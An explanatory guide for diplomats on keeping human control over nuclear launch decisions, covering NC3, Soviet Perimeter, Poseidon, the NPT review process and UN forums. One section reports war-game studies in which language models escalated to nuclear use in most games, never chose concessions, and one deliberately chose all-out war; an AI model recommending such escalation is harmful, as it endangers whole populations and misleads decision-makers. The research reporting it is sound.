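# Raising Autonomous Nuclear Weapons at NPT Review Conferences and in UN Disarmament Forums

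## Nuclear command, automation and the NPT: what a newcomer needs to know

An autonomous nuclear system is a nuclear weapon, its carrier or its launch system that can perform a critical step, such as launching or choosing a target, without a human decision at that moment. Many governments want a rule that keeps such decisions with people. They have pressed for it mainly at the conferences that review the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which aims to prevent the spread of these weapons, and in the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted resolution 80/23 on the subject in December 2025. Few governments oppose the idea openly. *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet from the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, lists commitments to human control by all five states that the NPT recognises as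 having nuclear weapons, and similar statements by India and Pakistan. The wording varies, and these states have not agreed on definitions of the terms they use.

### How a launch decision is made

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, procedures and people that a state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and send the order. More is public about the American system than about any other. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives an estimate of 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe the standard for the whole system as "always/never". The forces must always be able to carry out a president's order, and no weapon may ever go off without one or by accident. These demands conflict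 because a change that makes a wanted launch more certain can also make an unwanted one easier.

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), written for the Federation of American Scientists, describes how the United States would detect and assess a missile attack. Satellites with infrared sensors pick up the heat of a missile's engines almost at once. Ground stations process the data and pass it to three command centres, in Colorado, in Nebraska and at the Pentagon, where staff judge how likely it is that the attack is real. They look for confirmation from ground radars, which rely on a different physical principle and can pick up an intercontinental missile about ten minutes after launch. If confidence is high enough, officers bring in more and more senior people and finally the president. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably skip the intermediate steps.

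The president alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's note on launch authority. In an emergency conference, the commander of Strategic Command, who is responsible for the nuclear forces, would probably brief the president on the options. A military aide always keeps the prepared strike plans near the president in a briefcase called the "football". The president may pick one of these plans, ask for a new one if time allows, or do nothing. To give the order, the president reads out a code from a personal card, the "biscuit", as proof of identity. The Pentagon's command centre turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters and can send it within a minute.

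Launch crews then compare the codes in the message with codes from their own safes. On land, five two-officer crews together control a squadron of 50 missiles, and two crews can fire them by turning their keys, even if the other three refuse. According to Knight-Boyle, land-based missiles can launch as little as two minutes after the crews receive the order, and submarines are ready to fire after about 15 minutes. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile in flight.

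A president who wants to fire back before an attack lands has to complete this whole sequence while the missiles are in flight. The Congressional Research Service puts the flight time at around 30 minutes for a missile from Russia and perhaps half that for one from a submarine near the American coast. After subtracting the mechanical steps, some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information, review the options and decide. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, described the system as "designed for speed and decisiveness. It's not designed to debate the decision."

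The ten-minute figure applies to the hardest case. A president can also wait, because submarines might survive an attack and bombers can take off early in a crisis. Analysts disagree about whether the United States should keep the option of prompt launch. Critics point to several false warnings during the Cold War, any of which would have led to global nuclear war if a president had acted on it in time. Defenders reply that a president would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack, and that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence. The dispute matters for automation because a shorter window gives planners more reason to hand work to machines and leaves people less time to notice when a machine is wrong.

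### Automation, autonomy and the loop

Machines already do much of the work of nuclear command. Satellites report heat plumes automatically, and launch crews enter a plan number into computers that set the targets. Computers have been part of nuclear command for decades, so it is too late to demand that they be kept out. It therefore matters which kind of machine a proposal covers and what that machine does.

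Automation means that a machine carries out a set step when a set condition occurs. Cortino and Murphy define "autonomous" command and control as a system that will execute operations without human input. Artificial intelligence (AI) is software for tasks that would otherwise call for human judgement, and today most of it has learned patterns from large amounts of data. The three overlap but are not the same. A nuclear launcher that fires when a seismic sensor registers an explosion would be autonomous without using AI, so a ban on AI would not cover it. A program that uses AI to summarise intelligence reports for a general is only decision support, meaning software that warns, analyses or proposes options to the people who decide. A ban on autonomous launch would not cover that program, even though it may strongly influence their decision.

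Diplomats usually describe the human role in a launch as being in, on or out of the loop. Suppose sensors report incoming missiles and a computer has readied a missile in its silo to launch in response. With a person in the loop, the missile stays in the silo until an officer approves the launch. With a person on the loop, the computer starts a countdown and launches the missile at zero unless the officer stops it. With people out of the loop, the sensor report triggers the launch and nobody can intervene.

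If the officer does nothing, whether because of doubt, a cut cable or a bomb on the command post, a system with a human in the loop does not launch, while one with a human on the loop does. On-the-loop supervision may be tolerable for a defensive gun that shoots down incoming rockets, where a few seconds' delay can be fatal and a mistake does only local damage. It is a much weaker safeguard for a weapon that nobody can call back.

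These terms come from debates about weapons in general. The Arms Control Association takes its definition of "in the loop" from one that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2012, under which a human operator must select and authorise specific targets. But a nuclear launch has many steps, and a person may be involved in some and not others. If a computer replaced the launch crews while the president still gave the order, a human would make the decision but no human would carry it out. The phrase also doesn't describe how good the decision is. A president with eight minutes to decide and a screen of machine assessments is in the loop, but may be open to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement, especially under time pressure. According to Cortino and Murphy, the United States objected in a 2024 UN report that "human in the loop" obscures the nature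 of autonomous platforms, because many platforms in common use already involve very little human interaction.

### The NPT bargain

No legal framework requires nuclear-armed states to keep a human in the loop. The NPT is the obvious place to look for one because almost every state belongs to it. The treaty opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. Its text, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, has only eleven articles. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Those states are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and no country can join the group later.

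Under Article I these five undertake not to pass nuclear weapons to anyone or help others to get them. Under Article II all other parties undertake not to acquire them, and under Article III they accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In exchange, they have the right to peaceful nuclear technology under Article IV, and under Article VI every party, nuclear-armed or not, undertakes to negotiate "in good faith" on measures that would soon end the nuclear arms race and lead to nuclear disarmament. Article VI sets no deadline or numerical targets, but according to UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, it is the only binding commitment to disarmament that the nuclear-weapon states have made in a multilateral treaty. That is why the other parties return to it at every meeting.

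The UN office counts 191 states that have joined. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and South Sudan is also outside. Because of the 1967 cutoff, India, Israel and Pakistan could join only as states without nuclear weapons, which would mean dismantling their arsenals first, as South Africa did before joining in 1991. North Korea's status is disputed. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance*, it announced its withdrawal on 10 January 2003, effective the next day, although Article X requires three months' notice. North Korea argued that it had already served all but one day of that notice in 1993, before suspending an earlier withdrawal. There is no definitive legal opinion, so some lists have 190 parties and others 191. A promise made under the NPT therefore covers the five nuclear-weapon states, while the other four nuclear-armed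 states are either outside the treaty or deny that it binds them.

### The review cycle and the veto

Article VIII of the NPT provides for periodic conferences to review how the treaty is working. The parties agreed on the present schedule in a 1995 decision, reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Materials from Previous Review Conferences* (2026). A Review Conference meets every five years, and a Preparatory Committee normally meets for ten working days in each of the three years before it. The parties also agreed that each conference should "look forward as well as back", judging the past period and identifying what to do next. The pandemic delayed the 2020 conference until 2022.

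The conference lasts four weeks. Three Main Committees divide up the treaty, and Main Committee I covers Article VI. The president of the conference uses their drafts to assemble an outcome document, which the parties try to adopt at the end. The document is a political commitment, so a government that ignores it does not breach the treaty. An amendment to the treaty would be legally binding, but it needs the votes of a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party on the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

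Where a sentence appears in the document can matter as much as its wording. In 2010 the section reviewing past performance carried a note that it was the president's responsibility and reflected, to the best of his knowledge, what had taken place. The whole conference had agreed only to the conclusions and recommendations for action.

Consensus means adoption without a formal objection, and MP-IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026*, an analysis from an Indian defence research institute, concludes that it effectively gives each state a veto. This veto comes from practice more than law. Under Rule 28 of the rules of procedure, included in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Materials related to the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), the conference should make every effort to reach consensus on matters of substance. If that fails, the president must defer the question for 48 hours, after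 which the conference may decide by two thirds of those present and voting, provided they include a majority of all participating states. A majority could in principle use this rule to outvote a nuclear-weapon state, but the resulting political promise would have little value because the government that has to keep it would have objected to it.

The first NPT review conference was held in 1975, and five of the eleven so far have ended in agreement. The results since 1995 are listed below. The reasons for failure come from MP-IDSA for conferences up to 2022, and from the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) for the latest one.

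| Conference | Result | What the parties agreed, or what divided them |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Agreement | Indefinite extension of the treaty, a stronger review process, principles for disarmament, a resolution on the Middle East |
| 2000 | Agreement | Thirteen practical steps towards disarmament |
| 2005 | No agreement | The aftermath of the Iraq war and the rejection of earlier disarmament commitments |
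| 2010 | Agreement | A 64-point action plan |
| 2015 | No agreement | A proposed Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction |
| 2022 | No agreement | Russia's objection to language in the draft during its war in Ukraine |
| 2026 | No agreement | Iran's nuclear programme |

None of the failures in the table was caused by disagreement over automation. Every delegation can accept a sentence on human control, and it can still be lost because two governments disagree about something else. In 2026, the reference to human control had already been dropped from the draft before the president gave up on adoption.

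A failed review conference does not cancel what earlier ones agreed. Under the 2026 agenda, Main Committee I was to take into account the 1995 decisions, the 2000 final document and the 2010 conclusions. Anyone drafting language on human control can therefore build on texts that all parties, including the five nuclear-weapon states, have already accepted.

### Where human control can enter

The NPT does not address who or what may launch a nuclear weapon. In Articles I and II, "control" concerns the transfer of control over weapons from one holder to another, and elsewhere the word refers to such things as the international supervision of disarmament. Article I forbids a transfer of control "to any recipient whatsoever", but this is a weak basis for arguing that a state may not hand its launch decision to a computer. The article is meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, and a state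 that automates its own arsenal has not given it to anyone else. A proposal on human control therefore needs some other basis in the treaty.

Article VI offers one, through its reference to the arms race. A competition to shorten decision times by machine is arguably part of such a race. The 2010 conference gave this argument some support by recognising the legitimate interest of states without nuclear weapons in constraining the "qualitative improvement" of those weapons (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Conclusions and Recommendations for Follow-on Actions*, 2010). A nuclear-weapon state can answer that a command network is not a weapon, and that a rule on human control would leave every warhead in place. Some supporters of disarmament may share the second objection for their own reasons.

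Nuclear risk reduction, the effort to make the use of nuclear weapons less likely while they exist, is a closer fit. The thirteen steps of 2000 included measures to reduce the weapons' "operational status", meaning how ready they are for immediate launch, and a smaller role for them in security policies, to minimise the risk of their use. Action 5 of the 2010 plan again addressed operational status and added the risk of accidental use. These measures bear on the launch chain because weapons at lower readiness leave more time for a decision, which reduces the pressure to automate it. The wording of Action 5 is weak, however, as it only calls on the five nuclear-weapon states to "promptly engage with a view to" these ends.

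Article VIII offers the broadest basis for raising automated launch. It provides for reviews of the treaty's operation to assure that the aims of the preamble, as well as the provisions, "are being realised". The preamble begins with the devastation of nuclear war and the need to make every effort to avert it, so a delegation can argue that automated launch bears on the treaty's purposes without accusing anyone of a breach. This is the easiest case to make, and it gets the issue heard, but it places no duty on any nuclear-weapon state.

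## Deciding which systems and functions to restrain

A delegation's proposal has to state what it would restrain, whichever article of the NPT it relies on. People use "autonomous nuclear weapons" to mean a machine that could order retaliation after an attack had killed the leadership, an uncrewed vehicle that carries a warhead across an ocean, or AI software that helps officers interpret a warning. A rule aimed at one of these may not cover the others, and a rule broad enough for all of them would probably also cover missiles that the nuclear-armed states have relied on for decades.

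### Perimeter and automated launch authority

Perimeter, which Western writers often call the "Dead Hand", is a Soviet system meant to make retaliation possible even if an attack kills the country's leaders and cuts their communications. It entered service in the mid-1980s. Its best-documented part is a group of command missiles that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads and broadcast launch orders in flight to surviving nuclear missiles.

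Much less is certain about what sets off the command missiles. The journalist Nicholas Thompson, who interviewed people with knowledge of the system, described the sequence on American public radio, in a broadcast whose transcript is on the site of KPBS (2009). A fuller version, from the magazine *Wired*, appears in IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*:

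1. In a crisis, a senior official switches the system on.
2. The system looks for evidence that a nuclear weapon has hit Soviet soil.
3. If it finds such evidence, it checks for working communication links to the General Staff. If the links work, and some 15 minutes to an hour pass without further signs of attack, it shuts down.
4. If the links are dead, it transfers launch authority to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker.

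On this account, one person acts at the beginning and another at the end. In between, the machine determines that the country has been hit, infers that the leadership is gone and hands over the power to launch. A human is still in the loop, but may be a junior officer who knows little beyond what the machine has just reported.

Former Soviet officials disagree about whether firing the command missiles always required a human decision. A Pentagon contractor interviewed them around the end of the Cold War, and Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published the results in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. General Andrian Danilevich said the Soviets had explored a trigger that would fire the missiles automatically, on signals from light, seismic, radiation and air-density sensors, but found it "too dangerous and unreliable" and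 halted the work. Several other interviewees said the automatic trigger was deployed, but was to be activated only in a crisis.

Later Russian accounts do not settle whether Perimeter could launch fully automatically. *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*, a post on russiandefpolicy, a blog that translates Russian military news, carries two of them. Mikhail Timoshenko, a retired colonel, wrote that Perimeter assessed the situation and made decisions independently, and that Russia took it off duty in June 1995. But General Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, said in 2018 that it was working and had even been improved. He did not describe its sensors or how it is activated. There is therefore fairly good evidence for the command missiles and a crisis switch, but a fully automatic launch, then or now, remains conjecture.

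People fear that such a system will falsely indicate an attack. RAND, an American policy research organisation, studied how Russia and the United States might inadvertently enter a nuclear war. It used fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to the events that must combine to cause it. Its three main scenarios were a false indication from the Dead Hand, a false alarm from early warning and the escalation of a conventional war near Russia. According to Thompson, a mistaken launch by the Dead Hand would require the system to be on, the sensors to register an explosion, the links to fail and the duty officer to fire. But these events are not independent, because one nuclear explosion in Moscow during a crisis, whether from an accident or a terrorist bomb, could trigger the sensors and cut the links at the same moment.

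A ban on launch without a human decision would outlaw the fully automatic trigger but not Thompson's version, in which a machine transfers launch authority to an officer, who fires. To cover that version, a proposal would have to forbid machines from transferring launch authority. It would need careful limits, because states also delegate authority in advance by ordinary means. British submarine commanders, for example, carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions to follow if their government no longer exists.

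### Poseidon, Burevestnik and uncrewed carriers

Poseidon is an uncrewed, nuclear-powered Russian underwater vehicle, about 20 metres long and 2 metres across, that would carry a nuclear warhead to an enemy coast or fleet. Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile whose designers claim it has practically unlimited range. Russia announced successful tests of both in October 2025. In 2026 President Putin said that work on them was in its final stage, according to a report by the Russian television channel ТВЦ, *Путин сообщил о завершающей стадии работ над "Буревестником" и "Посейдоном"*.

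Neither statement means that the weapons are on duty. Nilsen's *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (2026) reported in August that the Khabarovsk, a submarine built to carry Poseidon, was on sea trials in the White Sea. The navy's commander, Admiral Alexander Moiseyev, said in mid-2026 that the fleet already had a carrier (Military Watch Magazine, *Россия подтверждает*), but he was referring to a submarine, not the weapon. Russian specialists expect the first vehicles to go on duty before 2030, according to 凤凰网's *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*.

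There is little public evidence about how autonomous these weapons are. In the same Chinese report, the military analyst Dmitry Boltenkov says Poseidon can lie in wait in the ocean and set off when it receives a signal. Gazzetta's *Το «υποβρύχιο της Αποκάλυψης» βγήκε στη θάλασσα*, a Greek summary of an article in the British *Telegraph*, says Poseidon's exact capabilities are secret but reports a range of more than 9,600 kilometres. At its reported top speed of 110 to 130 kilometres an hour, covering that distance would take three to four days. Nobody outside the programme can say whether a commander could recall the vehicle on the way, or whether it could choose a different target on its own. Putin's announcement about Burevestnik covered the engine, the range and the tests, but gave no details of guidance or recall.

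There is also speculation that Poseidon could be linked to Perimeter, known as the Dead Hand. Honrada's *Новая российская подводная лодка с ядерными торпедами будет искать бреши*, the Russian version of an *Asia Times* analysis, cites a 2022 article in the naval journal *Proceedings* suggesting that Poseidon could become a semi-autonomous part of that system. A vehicle on the seabed might then start its attack because communications from Moscow had stopped. No official source supports the idea, so Russia could easily rebut a delegation that presented it as fact.

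The main danger with these carriers is that a war might end, or a warning prove false, while the weapon was still days from its target and out of contact. A vehicle that waits at sea could also be started by a mistaken or forged signal. A ban on uncrewed carriers of this type would stop both programmes but would not affect Perimeter or any AI adviser. It would also cover Russian weapons that Moscow presents as its answer to American missile defences, and Russia can block consensus.

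### Why ordinary missiles are a problem for the definition

A ballistic missile steers itself. During the few minutes its engines burn, an onboard computer compares the missile's measured motion with the planned path and corrects the difference. The warheads then coast through space and fall unguided on their targets. If an autonomous nuclear weapon is one that finds its way without human help, intercontinental missiles have been autonomous since the 1950s.

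A text that refers only to "artificial intelligence" leaves open which kind it means, and each government can choose the reading that suits it. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, a policy brief for the European Leadership Network, points out that during the Cold War states used rule-based AI, software that follows instructions people wrote in advance, for missile targeting and guidance and for launch logistics. Early warning was also partly automated. The machine-learning systems that worry people today are harder to check because their makers often cannot explain a particular output.

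A ballistic missile differs from a truly autonomous system in who decides on launch and target. People settle both before the missile leaves the silo, and its computer only carries out their instructions. The same is true of a Poseidon that sails straight to a chosen port on a president's order, although it is much slower. A Poseidon that waits at sea and starts by itself, or that chooses among targets, is truly autonomous.

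| A rule against ... | would cover | would miss |
|---|---|---|
| nuclear weapons that steer themselves after launch | Poseidon, Burevestnik and all existing ballistic and cruise missiles | Perimeter's trigger and AI advice |
| uncrewed carriers that travel or wait for days | Poseidon and probably Burevestnik | Perimeter, AI advice and ordinary missiles |
| launch or choice of target without a human decision | a fully automatic Perimeter and a Poseidon that starts itself | a Perimeter with an officer at the end, a Poseidon sent by order, and AI advice |
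| any AI in NC3 | warning and planning software, perhaps including decades-old programs | a trigger made of plain sensors and switches |

The third rule is the easiest to defend because it leaves existing missiles alone and does not depend on the technology inside the machine. Its weakness, shown in the last column, is that it does not address automation bias in the people who decide.

### AI in warning, planning and advice

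Nuclear-weapon states publish little about their use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and most lists of those uses are partly inference. General Anthony Cotton, as commander of US Strategic Command, acknowledged that it was considering "all possible technologies, techniques, and methods" to modernise NC3. Saltini reports him as saying that AI could automate data collection and processing and speed up data sharing with allies, and that a human would stay in the loop. She infers that the nuclear-weapon states broadly agree on using AI to gather intelligence, identify objects, combine data from many sensors into one picture and support decisions. AI might also check possible missile launches before officers brief their leaders, or compare possible responses.

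*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, draws on official papers and on technical, media and industry reports. In the United States, likely uses of AI include diagnostics for command systems, bomber maintenance and management of the warhead stockpile. The US national laboratories use OpenAI's models. For China, the reports point to AI for precision guidance in the DF-26 missile and for situational awareness and decision-making in radars, early-warning platforms and bombers. Indian officials discuss AI for border drones and counter-terrorism. A 2022 report by India's defence production department covers a wide range of military AI without using the word "nuclear", although Saalman finds signs of AI in the manufacture of nuclear-capable missiles.

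In all these uses, the machine filters, labels or ranks information, and a person acts on the result. The fear is that it will report a nonexistent attack, miss a real one, or suggest a bad option to someone with no time to question it. Saltini adds that attackers could tamper with AI systems in ways that older software did not allow. In her analysis, the danger of a particular use depends on the kind of model, where it is used, and the human control and backup systems around it. AI for training exercises carries much less risk than AI that judges whether missiles are in the air.

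A ban on autonomous launch would not affect any of this. A ban on all AI in NC3 would cover much of it, including harmless maintenance tools, but would miss an intelligence program outside the nuclear network whose conclusions reach the president by another route. A delegation that wants to go beyond launch would do better to name functions, for example by asking that no AI system be the only source of an attack warning, or that software not recommend nuclear strikes. These requests are narrower and easier to explain, but governments would still find it hard to prove compliance without exposing secrets.

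### What the false alarms show

On 9 November 1979, data simulating a large Soviet attack got into the live warning computers of the American command in Colorado. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no sign of an attack and stood the alert down. Twice in June 1980, three days apart, a faulty computer chip there put false numbers of incoming missiles on displays that should have shown zeros. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, suspected an error and waited for confirmation instead of passing the alarm up the chain of command. None came, because the satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket engines.

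In a later case, in 1995, Russian radars picked up a Norwegian research rocket, and the warning network activated the nuclear briefcases of President Yeltsin, his defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. According to FAS's *Strategic Command and Control*, the three conferred and watched the rocket's track on their terminals while the forces received a signal to raise their readiness. The alert ended after about eight minutes, perhaps two minutes before the deadline for a decision.

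In all four cases a machine gave wrong information and people looked for a second source before acting. This is good evidence against launching automatically on a warning. It is weaker evidence against Perimeter, which, according to published accounts, responds to nuclear explosions on the ground and not to satellite images, so the sunlight that caused the 1983 false alarm would not have set it off. Not all the errors were mechanical, since in 1979 someone had allowed test data into a live system. We also cannot estimate from four cases that ended safely how often people would fail to catch such an error.

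On an ordinary day, a single alarm is poor evidence of an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a real attack that day is one in a million, and that a warning system catches 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Over a million days it would produce about one true alarm and 100 false ones, so any given alarm would have about a 1% chance of being real. If better software cut false alarms to a tenth, that chance would rise to about 9%. But if the daily chance of attack were one in a thousand, as it might be in a severe crisis, the original system's alarms would be right about 91% of the time. How much an alarm should be trusted therefore depends heavily on how likely an attack was beforehand, which is a political judgement.

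People may not keep exercising that judgement when they work with a more capable machine. In a 1999 laboratory experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was usually, but not always, right. On the monitoring task, these participants did worse than those without an aid. They missed events that the computer failed to flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) later tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft with the help of a human or AI adviser. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly, while those with a little knowledge trusted it too much. This excess trust levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Neither experiment involved nuclear officers, who train for years and know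 that false alarms happen. Still, the results make it risky to assume that a person who can overrule the machine will do so.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The newest evidence comes from large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three of them, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could be different, from a 30-step ladder that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller weapons for the battlefield, and 76% of the games reached threats of a strategic strike. The models never chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Opponents backed down after only about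 a quarter of nuclear threats.

The rules of the game account for part of these figures. To simulate accidents, Payne's program sometimes replaced a chosen move with a more aggressive one, which happened at least once in 86% of the games. Two of the three all-out wars happened this way, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser step. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit, but the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. The states were fictional and the games had winners, which may itself push a player away from compromise.

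*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a different method and got less alarming results. Researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, with real states as the decision-makers. Eight models answered each version of a question five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of answers and to threaten their use in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. These results are hard to compare directly with Payne's, because Payne counted whole games, each with many chances to escalate, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers to multiple-choice questions.

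Their most useful finding for a diplomat is probably that the answers were unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, the models chose nuclear threats or use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the states' real doctrines, and the researchers do not call it bias. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic strike raised the share for three models, by up to 8 percentage points. The language of the prompt may also matter. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommended a strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese than in English.

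None of these tests shows what a government would do with such a model. No government proposes to let a language model command nuclear forces, and neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same scenarios for comparison. An earlier war game about a US–China crisis, which both cite, compared models with national-security experts and found that the models could be more aggressive, but it had no nuclear options. Developers have since released newer models. The simulations therefore provide little evidence about Perimeter or Poseidon. They are relevant to AI that advises leaders, where they support the modest claim that an adviser that changes its answer when asked again should not draw up nuclear options under time pressure.

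### The argument that automation makes war less likely

Thompson offers the best-known defence of Perimeter. A Soviet leader who saw missiles on radar believed he had about ten minutes to fire or lose the ability to do so. Because Perimeter guaranteed retaliation, he could wait to see whether the radar was right. On this view, the system's main purpose was to restrain the Soviet leadership itself, and Thompson judged that "overall, it made us safer". This is a serious argument because it addresses the danger that the false alarms revealed.

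Much of the benefit of the Soviet Perimeter system does not depend on automation. Thompson compares Perimeter to the American command aircraft that stayed in the air around the clock during the Cold War so that someone could order retaliation if Washington were destroyed. Leaders are calmer when they know their power to retaliate will survive, and people in a protected or moving command post can provide that assurance. Automation adds speed, but it removes the possibility of human hesitation, which supporters of human control want to keep. The Soviets also kept Perimeter secret from the Americans, so it could not deter them from trying to win by killing the Soviet leadership.

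A second argument is that automation makes threats more believable. Survey experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, which Payne cites, suggest this may be true of nuclear threats because automated systems leave less room for a human to back down. If this is right, a government might gain from automating its retaliation and announcing it. But the credibility comes from giving up the chance to stop after a mistake, and if both sides did this, an error by one system could trigger automatic retaliation from the other.

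The case for AI in early warning is easier to accept. Saalman reports that a 2018 study at Tsinghua University in Beijing argued that better reconnaissance could give leaders more reliable information where nuclear-armed states distrust each other. In 2022, a Chinese academic similarly argued that AI could make detection more reliable and reduce misjudgements. The arithmetic above partly supports them, since fewer false alarms make each alarm more informative. Saltini agrees that AI can help when its task is narrow and other systems check it. But she objects that current models can be confidently wrong in unfamiliar situations, and nobody has real training data for a nuclear attack.

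The Tsinghua authors also saw a danger in the same technology, because better reconnaissance can find an opponent's mobile missile launchers as well as detect its attacks. A state that expects to lose its launchers has more reason to fire early, and may rush unsafe AI into service to keep up. They described this as a Chinese and Russian concern about American technology. Vulnerability also raises the risk from false alarms. Podvig (2006) argued in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* that cutting the strategic missiles on high alert to about 500 warheads on each side would not reduce the danger, because it would leave Russia's forces about as exposed to a first strike as before.

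This affects who will accept a ban on automated launch. A state whose submarines and command posts are likely to survive an attack gives up little by agreeing, but a state that doubts its own survival would lose a possible safeguard. It may ask for something in return, such as limits on the weapons and sensors that threaten its forces. A delegation drafting a proposal should expect that demand and decide beforehand whether it is willing to tie a narrow rule about human decisions to a much larger negotiation.

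## Choosing the forum

Governments discuss nuclear weapons and military AI in many forums, but none of them deals mainly with the automation of nuclear launch. A delegation therefore has to fit its proposal into a forum's existing work. The table compares eight forums as they stood in early December 2026.

| Forum | Who takes part | Mandate | How it decides | Next meeting | Result on human control of nuclear weapons |
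|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT review process | The treaty's parties, including the five nuclear-weapon states | Review of the treaty | Consensus in practice | 2028, on the normal schedule | Language dropped from the 2026 draft |
| First Committee of the General Assembly | All 193 UN members | Any disarmament question; recommendations only | Majority vote | October 2027 | Resolution 80/23 |
| Conference on Disarmament | 65 states, including all nine nuclear-armed states | Negotiation of disarmament treaties | Consensus, even on procedure | January 2027 | National statements, such as India's in February 2026 |
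| UN Disarmament Commission | All UN members | Recommendations and guidelines | Consensus | Spring 2027 | Guidelines on other subjects |
| Talks on lethal autonomous weapons | 128 parties to a convention on conventional weapons | An instrument on such weapons by 2028 | Consensus | 2027 | None directly |
| Informal exchange on military AI | UN members and non-governmental organisations | Discussion | Takes no decisions | Only if the General Assembly calls one | Warnings by participants; no agreed measures |
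| REAIM summits | More than 80 governments in 2026 | Voluntary principles on military AI | Each government endorses the text or declines | No fixed schedule | A nuclear clause in 2024 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 75 parties, none of them nuclear-armed | A complete ban | Consensus in practice; two thirds of the parties can amend the treaty | Regular meetings every two years | A call for human control in December 2026 |

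Most of the effort so far has gone into the NPT and the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security. The other forums still matter to a delegation that works only in those two, because a government that dislikes a proposal can always suggest that it belongs in one of them.

### The Conference on Disarmament and the Disarmament Commission

The Conference on Disarmament, in Geneva, is the only standing multilateral body for negotiating disarmament treaties. Its members include India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, as well as the five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states. The Conference negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention and then, until 1996, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but it has not produced a treaty since.

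The members decide everything by consensus, including what to work on each year, so one government can stop talks before they begin. In 2009 they agreed on a programme of work, but Pakistan then blocked the steps needed to carry it out because it objected to planned talks on ending production of material for bombs. A dispute like this could delay a proposal on human control even if every member found the proposal acceptable. Belskaya (2026), in *Statement by Permanent Representative of Belarus L.Belskaya at Plenary Meeting*, blamed the deadlock on "an imbalance of interests" and deep disagreement about security. She said Belarus had no immediate recipe for ending it.

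The Conference is more useful as a place to go on record. On 24 February 2026 India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told it that "the decision to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans". India had abstained on resolution 80/23 less than three months earlier. *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (Ballawar, 2026) attributes the abstention to India's view that the resolution took too little account of nuclear-armed states outside the NPT, and that lasting norms have to come from inclusive, consensus-based processes. Ballawar used to work with India's foreign ministry but writes in a personal capacity, so this is an interpretation of the vote, not India's official reason.

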